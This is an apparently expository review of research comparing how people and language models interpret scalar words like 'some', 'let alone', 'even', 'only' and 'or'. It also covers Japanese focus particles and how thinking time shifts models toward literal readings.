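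We learn little from a model's success with "some" if the context never changes. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) tested 20 people and four models on 36 items, six for each of six triggers, including sarcasm, numbers and "some". In one item, a speaker with lots of homework says, "I've done some of it." GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the intended reading for every item with "some" and for every matching literal item. But the literal items had "all" in place of "some", so a model could get them right from the two words alone.

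Kang scored two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, by surprisal. Both were right on all three items with "some" and on four of the six items for this trigger overall, so they were right on only one of the three items with "all". They may have preferred "not all" whatever the speaker said.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) holds the wording fixed and varies the context, though it tests other kinds of implicature. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he is ordering her to stop playing. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she conveys that she hasn't done hers. Models chose among five interpretations, and the wrong ones fitted the same question in other situations, so models could not find the answer from the wording alone. On 400 hard items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, and people averaged 88%. Arai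 and Ren chose some of these items because models and people had disagreed about them, which makes the gap look larger than it would on ordinary items.

The models often inferred too much. When an older sibling offered to carry some of a younger one's heavy shopping, people took this as an offer of help, but one model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." An experimenter who looks only for missing implicatures would overlook this kind of error.

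### "Some" as a polite hedge

Politeness affects a different step of Grice's reasoning. The statement with "all" may be highly relevant, and the speaker may know that it is true, but politeness gives her a reason not to say it. The listener can no longer assume that a speaker who believed the stronger statement would have made it.

*When Do LLMs Say “Some”?*, a 2026 preprint, compares Mandarin speakers with DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The situations were either face-threatening, where a blunt remark could embarrass or offend someone, or neutral. In both, a statement was true of either all or most of the people or things in question. In the first experiment, participants completed sentences by choosing one of seven quantifiers. In the second, they judged how acceptable it was to say "some" when a stronger word was true, and how acceptable it was to state the facts in full.

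People used and accepted "some" more often when the facts were embarrassing, and became much less willing to accept the blunt truth. The models generally accepted vague statements in these situations but did not reliably rate blunt ones lower. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, was more sensitive to context than the other two models and closer to people, although the improvement was modest. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that thinking improves context-dependent inferences, but DeepSeek-R1 differs from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that its training to reason caused the improvement.

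The preprint mainly tests when a speaker may say "some". A model could do well by learning that people are vague when they are being polite, without changing what it infers from the word. Interpreting the word is harder, even for people. *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* examines whether "Some people hated your idea" means that not everyone hated it, which is hard to judge in polite contexts. Across eight experiments, a long pause before the statement helped people more than an opening "Well", apparently because it prepared them for bad news. Most written dialogues leave out pauses, so a model that reads them lacks this cue.

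### Scalar words in blog posts

In *SIPeN*, a Japanese study of English text, Sano, Doi and colleagues (2025) took their contexts from 108 personal blog posts on subjects like health, weather and wildlife. They searched the posts for quantifiers, numbers and adjectives that belong to a scale, and found 387 sentences. They replaced the scalar word with a stronger or weaker one to make 1,076 pairs. For example, a sentence about "many birds" drinking had versions with "all", "most", "some" and "few".

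The models read everything that came before the sentence in the blog post, then answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to whether the text implied the altered sentence. A reader who draws the implicature should answer "No" to "most birds", since the writer said only "many", while a literal reader should answer "Maybe". Sano and colleagues scored each answer against both readings.

| Model | Quantifiers, implicature | Quantifiers, literal | Numbers, implicature | Numbers, literal |
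|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 56.7% | 76.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 54.9% | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.8% | 33.6% | 92.6% | 2.9% |

Sano and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at scalar implicatures with quantifiers. But they set the correct answers by a rule that ignores context, without asking any readers. If a blog post makes the stronger word irrelevant, a sensitive reader should answer "Maybe", which counts as an error in the implicature score. Degen's ratings suggest that many sentences would be like this.

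The rule also puts "few" below "some" on the same scale, so it treats "many birds" as literally entailing "few birds". The two contradict each other, so "No" is the right answer on any reading. The prompt is also ambiguous. It is worded "Does the given context imply the following sentence?", and a literal reader could reasonably answer "No" when a sentence merely doesn't follow. Both problems make the implicature scores harder to interpret.

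The study tests whether models take "some" to exclude "many", one step up the scale, or "most", two steps up, but not whether they take it to exclude "all". GPT-4o gave the implicature answer for 17.7% of the pairs with "many" and 35.4% of those with "most", and Llama 3.1 70B did so for about 49% and 73%. This makes sense because "some" suggests "not most" more clearly than "not many". But each sentence appeared in only one context, so we cannot tell from the study whether the context affected any answer.

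### What a model must do to count as sensitive to context

The table below gives invented probabilities of "not all the students passed" for four kinds of model. In each cell, the first number is the probability after the question "Did all the students pass?" and the second is the probability after "Did any students pass?"

| Model | "Some did." | "I haven't heard." | "Only some did." |
|---|---|---|---|
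| Uses the context | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Reacts to the word "some" | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Reads "some" literally | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Reacts to "all" in the question | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The models in the top and bottom rows give identical answers after "Some did" and differ only after "I haven't heard", which carries no information about the exam. The bottom model's belief still falls by 0.50 after "I haven't heard", so its shift comes from the question alone. Subtracting that fall from the fall after "Some did" leaves 0.50 for the top model, which uses the context, and zero for the bottom model, which reacts to the question. The answers after "Only some did" should not change in any model.

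The researcher should also vary what the speaker knows while keeping the question about "all". "Some did" should produce a weaker inference from a teacher who has marked only half of the exams than from one who has marked them all. Both questions contain "all", so a model that reacts only to that word would respond the same way in each case. Sano and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark of 40 conversation templates, based on an experiment by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller on knowledge and implicature. GPT-3's predictions on it were inconsistent. Both tests need several word pairs besides "some" and "all", since people's rates of inference differ widely between pairs.

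The size of the expected shift should come from human answers to the same items. The question "Did any students pass?" weakens the inference but doesn't always remove it, so a model's drop from 0.90 to zero would be too large.

Degen's sentences also allow a test on natural conversation. A researcher could ask a model to rate each sentence with its own preceding utterances, with none, and with utterances from another conversation. If the ratings matched people's equally well in all three conditions, the model would be responding to the sentence alone.

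## Inferences carried by only, even, let alone and or

Like "only", some other expressions carry an inference regardless of the question being answered. "Even Mike can bake a cake" conveys that Mike is an unlikely baker, and "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" conveys that the huge rock is harder to lift. Unlike "only", these expressions don't affect whether the sentence is true. If the speaker can lift neither rock, her sentence is true even if the tiny rock is harder to lift. Grice called such inferences conventional implicatures, because they come from the words themselves and not from reasoning about the speaker. They are still hard to withdraw. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one; in fact, the huge one is easier" sounds wrong in nearly any conversation.

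### "Let alone" and its relatives

In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". They call these paired-focus constructions because each joins two highlighted phrases and places the second higher on a scale. They wrote about 3,500 sentence pairs for each expression, using scales such as small to large and bad to good.

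In one item, the context is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." The follow-up "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" fits it, and the same sentence with "harder" contradicts it. A model might prefer "easier" just because it knows about rocks. Scivetti and colleagues therefore compared this preference with the one after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which says nothing about which rock is harder. The method is the difference between two differences again:

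Δ(s) = S(harder | s) − S(easier | s)

accuracy = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[ Δᵢ(let alone) > Δᵢ(or) ]

Here S is surprisal, s is the context and k is the number of items. A model passes an item if "let alone" strengthens its preference for "easier" by any amount, so guessing would score 50%.

They tested 36 models on meaning and nearly all of them on form. The form tests measured whether a model detects ungrammatical uses such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which lacks the negation that "let alone" normally needs.

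| Model | Parameters | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Ettin decoder | 1 billion | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 80.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 61.7% | 99.3% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 36.2% | 98.0% |

Even the smallest models did well on the form of "let alone", but most models below about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on its meaning. The small Pythia scored 36.2% over thousands of items, which is too low to be explained by guessing. In nearly two thirds of the items, "let alone" moved the model away from the correct follow-up.

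High accuracy on these items has two possible explanations. The model may have learned that "let alone" marks the second rock as harder to lift, or it may treat "let alone" only as a sign that the rocks are being compared and use world knowledge to determine which is harder. Scivetti and colleagues separated these explanations by reversing the adjectives. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift, so the predictions of a model that relied on world knowledge would shift in the wrong direction. The largest Pythia model usually followed the construction, though it did better on the plausible items. The smaller Ettin models learned the plausible items early in training but took much longer to score consistently above chance on the reversed ones. Their high scores in the table are therefore weaker evidence that they have learned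 what "let alone" means.

Scivetti and colleagues also compared versions of the largest Pythia model saved during training. The model had mastered the form long before its accuracy on meaning rose above chance. Gains in accuracy on meaning correlated with gains on a test of physical knowledge (0.48) but had no clear relation to gains in grammar.

### "Let alone" in models trained on little text

Scivetti and colleagues report that models trained on as much text as a child hears fail all their tests of meaning. The evidence for this claim comes from an earlier paper, *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), in which Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 97 million parameters on 100 million words. "Let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times in that text. The 36 models listed in the later paper were all trained on much more text, with BERT's training set the smallest at about 3 billion tokens.

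These models scored 88.1%, 96.5% and 98.6% on the three tests of ungrammatical uses. The meaning test checked whether a sentence such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" made "The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses" more likely than the reverse. An item counted as correct only if the model was also right with the colours swapped, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored 4.9%.

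Guessing doesn't explain a score that far below chance. A model would score zero if "let alone" pushed it towards "the black sunglasses are more expensive" whichever colour came first, because it would be right for one order and wrong for the other. It would also score zero if it reliably preferred the wrong follow-up. The differences in probability were mostly close to zero, so whatever the models were responding to had little effect.

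GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same items, but its prompt told it to understand the "let alone" construction, so its score doesn't measure the same thing as the small models' scores. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues object that red and black sunglasses don't suggest a scale, so a model might know what "let alone" means but fail to apply it to such arbitrary pairs. The small models also had both less training text and fewer parameters than the successful ones. Pythia with 160 million parameters was trained on about 260 billion tokens and failed too, so too little text is not the only possible reason for the small models' failure.

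Removing sentences from the training text gave a clearer result about form. Models trained without any of the four paired-focus constructions still scored 91.9% to 97.6% on the tests of ungrammatical uses, so they must have learned the restrictions from other sentences. Models trained without any sentence containing "let" or "alone" scored near zero on two of the three tests, but 62.9% on the test that removes the negation. These models could not have learned anything about "let alone", so part of that score probably comes from the control word, "and". Speakers often use "or" instead of "and" after a negation, which may make "and" less likely there.

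### "Even" and "only"

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* examines what "even" and "only" imply about a person's ability. Its 60 sentences described people doing things such as baking a cake, half with "even" and half with "only". A group of 108 people rated the ability of the person described from 1 to 5, and Llama 3.3 70B rated every sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale.

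| | "Even" | "Only" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

The model got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. Reversing the scale or turning it from horizontal to vertical did not change the pattern for either people or the model.

These ratings measure an inference from "only" that a speaker can cancel, not what the word entails. "Only Mike can bake a cake" entails that nobody else can, but not that Mike is a skilled baker. The speaker could add, without contradicting herself, that he is just the only one with an oven. The model gave every such sentence the top rating, so it may have treated a cancelable inference as certain. The scale can't show whether it did, because a 5 means that Mike is very able, not that the rater is very sure.

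Part of the exaggeration may also come from comparing many human raters with a single model. The human average falls below 5 as soon as some people choose 4, even if many others always choose 5. Running the model 20 times does not produce such disagreement. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 2 made almost no difference because the model gave nearly all its probability to one answer. Counting how many participants also gave 5 to every sentence with "only" would be more informative.

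### Presuppositions in Japanese

Japanese has a large set of focus particles, including *mo* ("also"), *sae* ("even"), and *dake* and *shika* (both "only"). Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, collected 5,737 pairs of sentences and asked seven models whether the second follows from the first. The models answered "yes", "no" or "unknown", or used the equivalent technical labels.

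Many pairs test presuppositions under a word like "might". "Taro came too" entails that Taro came and presupposes that somebody else did. "Taro might have come too" keeps the presupposition but loses the entailment, so a model that tracks the difference should still infer that somebody else came, but not that Taro did.

GPT-5.2 was correct on 85.1% of all pairs but only 41.5% of the 1,057 that involve presuppositions. It scored 47% on *mo* and 28% on *sae*. The presupposition of *mo* is well established, but linguists disagree about whether "Even Taro came" presupposes that others came. Whether the low score for *sae* reflects errors is therefore partly a matter of opinion, although most of the Japanese speakers who checked the items accepted the inference. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the presupposition pairs, at 53.6%, but only because it answered "yes" to most questions.

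A model might accept a presupposition and still deny that it "follows" in the strict logical sense. Mikami and Yanaka therefore also asked plain questions about 45 items with *mo*. After "Taro also submitted a report," they asked whether anyone else had. GPT-5.2 got 8.9% right, or four of the 45, and Llama 3.1 70B got 84.4%. The wording of the labels can't explain GPT-5.2's low score on these questions. The written reasoning of a smaller Japanese model suggests a cause. Given "Even Taro submitted a report," it wrote that the sentence did not specify whether others had, so it seems to have counted only what the sentence asserts.

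Most scores rose when the prompt included a worked example, in one case from 70.3% to 97.6%. But the example differed from the question only in its content words and always had the same answer as the question, so a model could get every item right by copying the example's answer. When the prompt contained one example of each answer, the model that had scored 97.6% scored 81.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored no better than without examples.

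The particle *shika* causes a different problem, because it requires a negated verb. "Only Taro came" is *Taro-shika ko-nakatta*, which closely resembles *Taro-wa ko-nakatta*, "Taro did not come". Smaller models often confused such pairs. In all five models that Mikami and Yanaka examined internally, the vector for a *shika* sentence was slightly closer to the vector for the negative sentence than to the one for the *dake* sentence with the same meaning.

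### What "or" conveys

Linguists dispute which of the inferences carried by "or" belong to the word's meaning. Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, studied three of these inferences alongside an ordinary scalar implicature. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the design still illustrates well how researchers have tried to use models in this dispute.

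| Inference | Sentence | What listeners conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball." | The speaker isn't certain of either colour and thinks both are possible |
| Distributive | "Every box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball." | Some boxes contain blue and some contain yellow, but neither colour is in all of them |
| Free choice | "This box might contain a blue ball or a yellow ball." | It might contain blue, and it might contain yellow |
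| Scalar | "It is possible that this box contains a blue ball." | It is not certain |

On the traditional account, all four are implicatures. The derivation of ignorance has two stages. The speaker could have made the stronger claim "blue", so she isn't certain of blue. She is certain that the box contains at least one of the colours, so if she thought yellow was impossible, she would be certain of blue. She therefore thinks yellow is possible, and by the same reasoning she thinks blue is possible. On this account, a listener must conclude that the speaker is uncertain before inferring that she thinks each colour is possible.

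The experiments with people tested this using three open boxes and a mystery box with the same contents as one of them. Suppose two of the open boxes contain only a yellow ball and the third contains a yellow ball and a blue ball. The mystery box must then contain a yellow ball and may also contain a blue one. Both colours are possible, but a speaker who can see the open boxes isn't uncertain about yellow. If all three open boxes contain only yellow balls, blue isn't possible. People accepted "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" more often in the first situation. They therefore seem to infer that both colours are possible without inferring uncertainty about both, which counts against the traditional account. They also drew the three inferences from "or" more readily than the scalar implicature.

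Tsvilodub and colleagues described the boxes in words and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to "good" and "bad" as judgements of the sentence. They kept the five models that did best on control items with clear answers. Some of these, including Llama 2 70B, drew the three "or" inferences but not the scalar implicature. Four of the five accepted the sentence about the mystery box more often when both colours were possible.

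The models' performance on control items weakens this result. Each experiment excluded people who scored below a threshold of 70% or 80% on these items, and none of the five models would have met the threshold in all three experiments. Llama 2 70B came closest, with 69%, 90% and 86%. On free choice, its answers explained none of the variation in people's answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues advise treating their results with caution, and suggest giving model evidence more weight when a model is consistent across related inferences, handles the controls, and improves with size the way children improve with age.

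Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, began with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern's account of "or", in which the literal meaning of "p or q" is (p ∨ q) ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇q, where ◇ means "it is possible that". The account is meant to explain why "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" normally sounds redundant but is fine if she is choosing between philosophy in France or Spain and mathematics in Germany or France. People completed such sentences with the repeated country 72.3% of the time after a context of this kind, and 28.2% of the time after a plain list of countries.

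Boguraev and colleagues tested 12 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally repeated the country in the right contexts. To find out how, they copied the internal activations for one "France" into an ambiguous later "France". This made the model more likely to continue with the subject that went with the copied "France", so it had stored the two mentions differently. The models were also sensitive to whether the countries came in the same order as before, whereas people showed no significant effect of order. The models' sensitivity to order fits a mechanism that copies words from earlier in the text. Boguraev and colleagues say that their explanation neither confirms nor refutes a formal analysis like Mandelkern's.

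### Does one mechanism produce several inferences?

To study whether two inferences have a common source, psychologists use structural priming, the tendency to process a sentence in the same way as a similar one just before it. If working out one inference affects how people handle the other, the two probably share a mechanism.

*Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2026) adapts a priming experiment that Tomasz Klochowicz and colleagues ran with people. "Fewer than three of the circles are red" is literally true if no circles are red, but listeners usually infer that some are. Likewise, "Each circle is red or blue" suggests that both colours occur. The linguist Maria Aloni attributes both inferences to a habit of ignoring situations in which a sentence is true because some set is empty. The "not all" inference from "some" should have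 a different source.

In some trials, the first sentence forced readers to accept a situation they normally ignore, because the only other picture was clearly wrong. The next sentence was always of the "fewer than three" type, shown with a picture containing no red circles and a covered picture to choose if the visible one didn't fit. If the two inferences share a mechanism, accepting the ignored situation once should make readers more willing to accept it again. The table shows how often they chose the picture with no red circles, averaged over trials that did and did not force them to accept that situation.

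| Sentence in the preceding trial | People | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At most two…" | 64.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| "Each… or…" | 44.0% | 72.3% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| "Some…" | 38.7% | 29.8% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Unrelated | 49.0% | 49.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Forcing the unusual reading made Gemma and Llama less likely to choose it next time, whichever sentence came first. GPT-5 nano showed no significant effect. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the effect seen in humans probably doesn't occur in these models, and that Llama processes sentences with "some" differently from the others.

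The priming results for Gemma and GPT-5 nano are weak evidence about mechanisms because these models accepted the picture nearly every time, which left priming almost no room to raise the rate. They may interpret "fewer than three" literally. Gemma also failed the basic accuracy check in 192 of its 320 runs, and Tanaka and colleagues describe their regression analysis of its results as inappropriate. Llama's rate had room to change, and its low rate after "some" does suggest a difference. But the negative effect of priming, the measure designed to show which inferences share a mechanism, was the same for all three sentence types.

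The pictures were also given as text, such as "4 yellow circles in the upper half". Aloni attributes the effect to people finding an empty set harder to represent than a concrete example. A model that reads a list of shapes and counts zero red circles may not have that difficulty, so it could lack the effect even if it processes language much as people do.

### Can a model's behaviour classify an inference?

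Someone who wants to use a model to decide whether a disputed inference is semantic or pragmatic needs an argument like this.

1. The model treats known entailments, presuppositions and implicatures differently, as people do.
2. It treats the disputed inference like one of these kinds.
3. So the disputed inference belongs to that kind.

The experiments above give reason to doubt line 1. GPT-5.2 often rejected presuppositions that Japanese speakers accept, and GPT-5 nano may have missed the inference from "fewer than three". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may generally lean towards literal readings because they learn language without experience of the world. A consistently literal model might still be useful for sorting inferences, because any inference it drew would probably be part of the literal meaning. But Qwen2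 almost always chose the enriched reading in Cho's paired choices.

Line 2 confuses how often an inference arises with what kind of inference it is. In van Tiel's experiment, everyone inferred "not free" from "cheap", although a speaker can say "It's cheap, in fact free" without contradiction. A model that learned this pair from text could draw that inference as reliably as it infers "not all" from "only some". A rate near 100% therefore doesn't show that an inference is an entailment, and the researcher also needs to test whether the speaker can cancel it.

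Even if both lines were true, the conclusion would be about the model. The theories in the "or" dispute describe how people interpret sentences, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge. A model whose answers match people's adds little to the evidence the human answers already provide, and one whose answers differ is a poor guide to human interpretation.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe a more modest role. They distinguish explanations of how something *could* happen from those of how it *actually* happens. They draw a comparison with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which symbols on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are of the same type. Segregated areas form even when the preference for similar neighbours is mild. The model doesn't show why any real city is segregated, but it undermines the belief that segregation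 requires strong prejudice.

Language models can also be counterexamples to claims that something is necessary. The largest Pythia model learned from text what "let alone" conveys, so a learner doesn't need physical experience, such as lifting rocks, to learn it. A model that reliably drew free choice inferences but never scalar implicatures would show that a learner can have one without the other, but not that people derive them separately. Suzuki and Sugawara add that researchers have to state what connects the measurement to the linguistic claim, and that a result is more credible when models with different designs and training data agree. The three models in the priming experiment disagreed, and so did the five in the mystery-box experiment.

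Models could still help with a disputed case, such as the exhaustivity of clefts, by suggesting what to test in people. The researcher would first check that the model rejects attempts to cancel the exclusion after "only", keeps the presupposition of "also" under "might", and changes its reading of "some" when the question changes. If it passed, she could apply the same three tests to clefts and run the most informative items with human participants.

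## Thinking time, model size and training

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this thinking off, limit it or let it run. Kou and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether this setting changes a model's reading of "some", which the experiments so far treat as a fixed property of the model. The setting changes the reading in most of their models, and two settings of one model can differ by 50 percentage points.

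### Changing only the thinking

Kou and colleagues tested 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and seven closed ones, available only through the companies' interfaces. The cleanest comparison comes from Qwen3, which has a thinking switch. Turning it off only adds an empty thinking block to the prompt, so the weights and the question stay the same. They compared three settings: thinking off, thinking capped at a fixed number of tokens, and complete thinking, which ends when the model stops on its own or reaches 8,192 tokens.

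In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model answers Yes or No to whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". Yes is the enriched reading and No is the literal one. The effect of thinking is the change in R, the share of enriched answers:

ΔR = R(complete thinking) − R(thinking off)

A negative ΔR means thinking made the model more literal. Neither answer counts as correct, whereas Cho's accuracy score always counted the enriched reading as correct. Most items come from the dataset by Jeretič and colleagues. The main comparison has only 26 to 33 items for each word, so Kou and colleagues repeated it for many models with 300 items per word.

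| Model | Settings compared | "Some" (points) | "Or" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off, complete | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off, complete | −21.8 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off, complete | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Empty block, complete | −50.0 | −57.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think | Empty block, complete | −11.5 | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low effort, high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
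| GPT-5 | Minimal effort, high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off, on | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off, on | +16.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off, up to 16,000 tokens | +21.2 | +10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off, high effort | +16.7 | +7.2 |

Qwen3-32B read "some" as "not all" in about 65% of its answers without thinking and about 15% with it. With thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, one shifted only in the Yes/No format, and five showed no significant change. The criterion for the 30 was lenient, since a change on either word was enough, but on the 300-item sets, 47 of 48 shifts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The shift toward literal readings also appeared in German and Chinese, though Qwen3-32B had translated those items and three of the 20 Chinese ones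 checked had errors.

Thinking made the models more literal on only some tasks. Qwen3-8B improved by 22.2 points on presuppositions, 10.7 on figurative language and 17.5 on indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to "Do you want a new challenge?" Its rate of drawing scalar inferences from pairs of adjectives like "good" and "excellent" rose only from 4.9% without thinking to 10.4% with it, and the rate fell in the smaller Qwen3-4B. People in Ronai and Xiang's experiment averaged 38.7% on that experiment's own set of pairs.

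Some of the items make the fall on "some" harder to interpret. In one, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether she believes "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The enriched answer is Yes, because "some but not all" conflicts with "all". Most people would probably say No, because someone who thinks that all teenagers criticize him hardly thinks it false that some do. A model that switches from Yes to No on this item has arguably improved.

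Kou and colleagues break down the results by type of pair for Qwen3.8-27B. Thinking lowered its enriched readings by 59.7 points when both sentences were negated and raised them by 56.2 points when only the first was. Neither effect is visible in the model's average change of −13.7 points on the full set. A breakdown for every model would show how much of the fall comes from the step from "some" to "not all". Kou and colleagues planned a comparison with human rates but did not run it, so we don't know which setting brings a model closer to people.

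### "Cancelling" what nobody withdrew

Kou and colleagues say that thinking "cancels" implicatures, but they use the word differently from Grice. In these items the speaker says only one sentence, and the model abandons "not all" although nobody has withdrawn it and nothing in the context counts against it.

A model could therefore "cancel" often in this sense and still be poor at noticing when a speaker withdraws an implicature. To test that ability, Kou and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on ImplicatureX, a dataset by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues that contains real withdrawals. Complete thinking lowered recognition of the scalar implicatures from 100% to 65.2% and raised recognition of the withdrawals from 46.4% to 94.2%. The gain may not reflect a separate skill, because a model that has become readier to reject "some, but not all" will tend to reject it after a withdrawal too.

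The starting figure of 46.4% also depends on the scoring method. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measured 82.6% for the same model without thinking. They counted any fall in the model's probability, however small. Kou and colleagues appear to have scored sampled answers, which miss small falls.

### Models whose direction depends on the question

The effect of thinking on Claude's answers depends on the answer format. In the Yes/No format, both Claude models gave more enriched answers with thinking. Kou and colleagues then offered three options: if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. In this format, thinking reduced Sonnet's enriched answers by 9.7 points across the logical words and barely changed Opus's.

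One further check removed the speaker's sentence and asked the same question. Sonnet still answered Yes 7.9 points more often with thinking than without, so part of its rise was a general increase in Yes answers. A second check asked whether the speaker had left open that the second statement was true, which makes No the enriched answer. Sonnet's enriched readings fell by 13 points on this version, while Opus's rose by 5. Sonnet's apparent gain in pragmatics is therefore mostly a change in how often it answers Yes, while Opus's seems to include a small real shift.

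DeepSeek-V4 ran only in the Yes/No format, so its rise in enriched readings could reflect either a real change in interpretation or a drift towards answering Yes. Mistral's open model Magistral-Small also seemed to give more enriched readings, but it was drifting towards Yes, as Sonnet did. With the reversed question, its enriched readings fell by 52.9 points.

The evidence from GPT-5 is stronger. Without the speaker's sentence, it said Yes 26.9 points more often at high effort. That should have raised its enriched readings in the Yes/No format, but they fell in both that format and the three-way one. Among the other closed models, GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not "some", and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change significantly on either word.

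Qwen3-8B's answers also depend on the wording. They became much more literal in the original and three-way formats, but with the reversed question the rate of enriched answers rose 22.7 points from near zero. The three-way format is weak evidence about interpretation because it tests entailment, or what must be true if the sentence is true, and the literal answer is therefore correct. The closed models gave enriched answers in this format at most 9% of the time at any setting.

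Free answers would avoid these problems, but Kou and colleagues could not score them reliably. Their best AI rater agreed with a panel of expert annotators at a kappa of only 0.57, so all the main results come from forced choices.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Kou and colleagues let a model finish its reasoning, then cut the text at different points to find where the reading changes. They cut it after 32 tokens and at later points up to 2,048, closed the thinking block at each cut and made the model answer. With no reasoning before the cut, the answers nearly matched those with thinking off. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, 35.8% were enriched, against 38.8% with thinking off. This suggests that cutting by itself has little effect on the answers.

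Qwen3-8B's figure for the "not all" reading rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end. Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

A cap on thinking produces the same reversal. These are the changes for Qwen3-8B compared with thinking off.

| Thinking allowed | "Some" (points) | "Or" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
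| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Complete | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A researcher who tested only a 128-token cap on thinking would conclude that thinking makes Qwen3-8B more pragmatic. The capped runs ended with a phrase about the user's limited time, which might have changed the answers. But cutting off thinking at 1,024 tokens without this phrase gave nearly the same result for "some", −24.4 points.

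Not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B started high and only fell, as did Phi-4-reasoning, which went from 61.5% to 9.0% on "some". Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed flat. Nearly all the models ended with a lower figure than they had near the beginning. This is uncertain for Qwen3.5-9B, because Kou and colleagues had to drop 1,163 of its 1,800 reasoning texts for giving an invalid answer at one or more cuts.

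They also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts for "some" gave an enriched answer at one or more early cuts and a literal one at the end. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one enriched answer at any of up to eight cuts is enough to count. If each of eight cuts gave an enriched answer 13% of the time, purely at random, the share of texts with at least one would be 1 − 0.87⁸, or about 67%. The averages at each cut are better evidence, since random variation would not make them rise by 16 points and then fall nearly to zero.

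The answer a model gives after its reasoning is cut off doesn't reveal what it "thought" at that point. In one published example, the model considers whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. Its reasoning describes the sentence as technically correct, then as not the most precise description, and ends by raising the possibility that the answer is No. The model then answers Yes. When reasoning wavers like this, cuts a few words apart can produce different answers. Kou and colleagues had predicted that words like "technically" would mark the shift to the literal reading. These words came before the shift in only 20.6% of the texts that had one, and they appeared in 39.1% of the texts that didn't.

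### Effort or default

Kou and colleagues designed the experiment around a dispute over how people draw implicatures. On the effort account, which goes back to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, drawing an implicature takes mental effort. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck found in 2004 that adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and that people reject it less often under a deadline. Other researchers found the same drop in rejections when people had to hold something in memory. On the default-and-cancel account, associated with Stephen Levinson, listeners automatically infer "not all" from "some", then drop the inference if it conflicts with the context or a check of the literal meaning.

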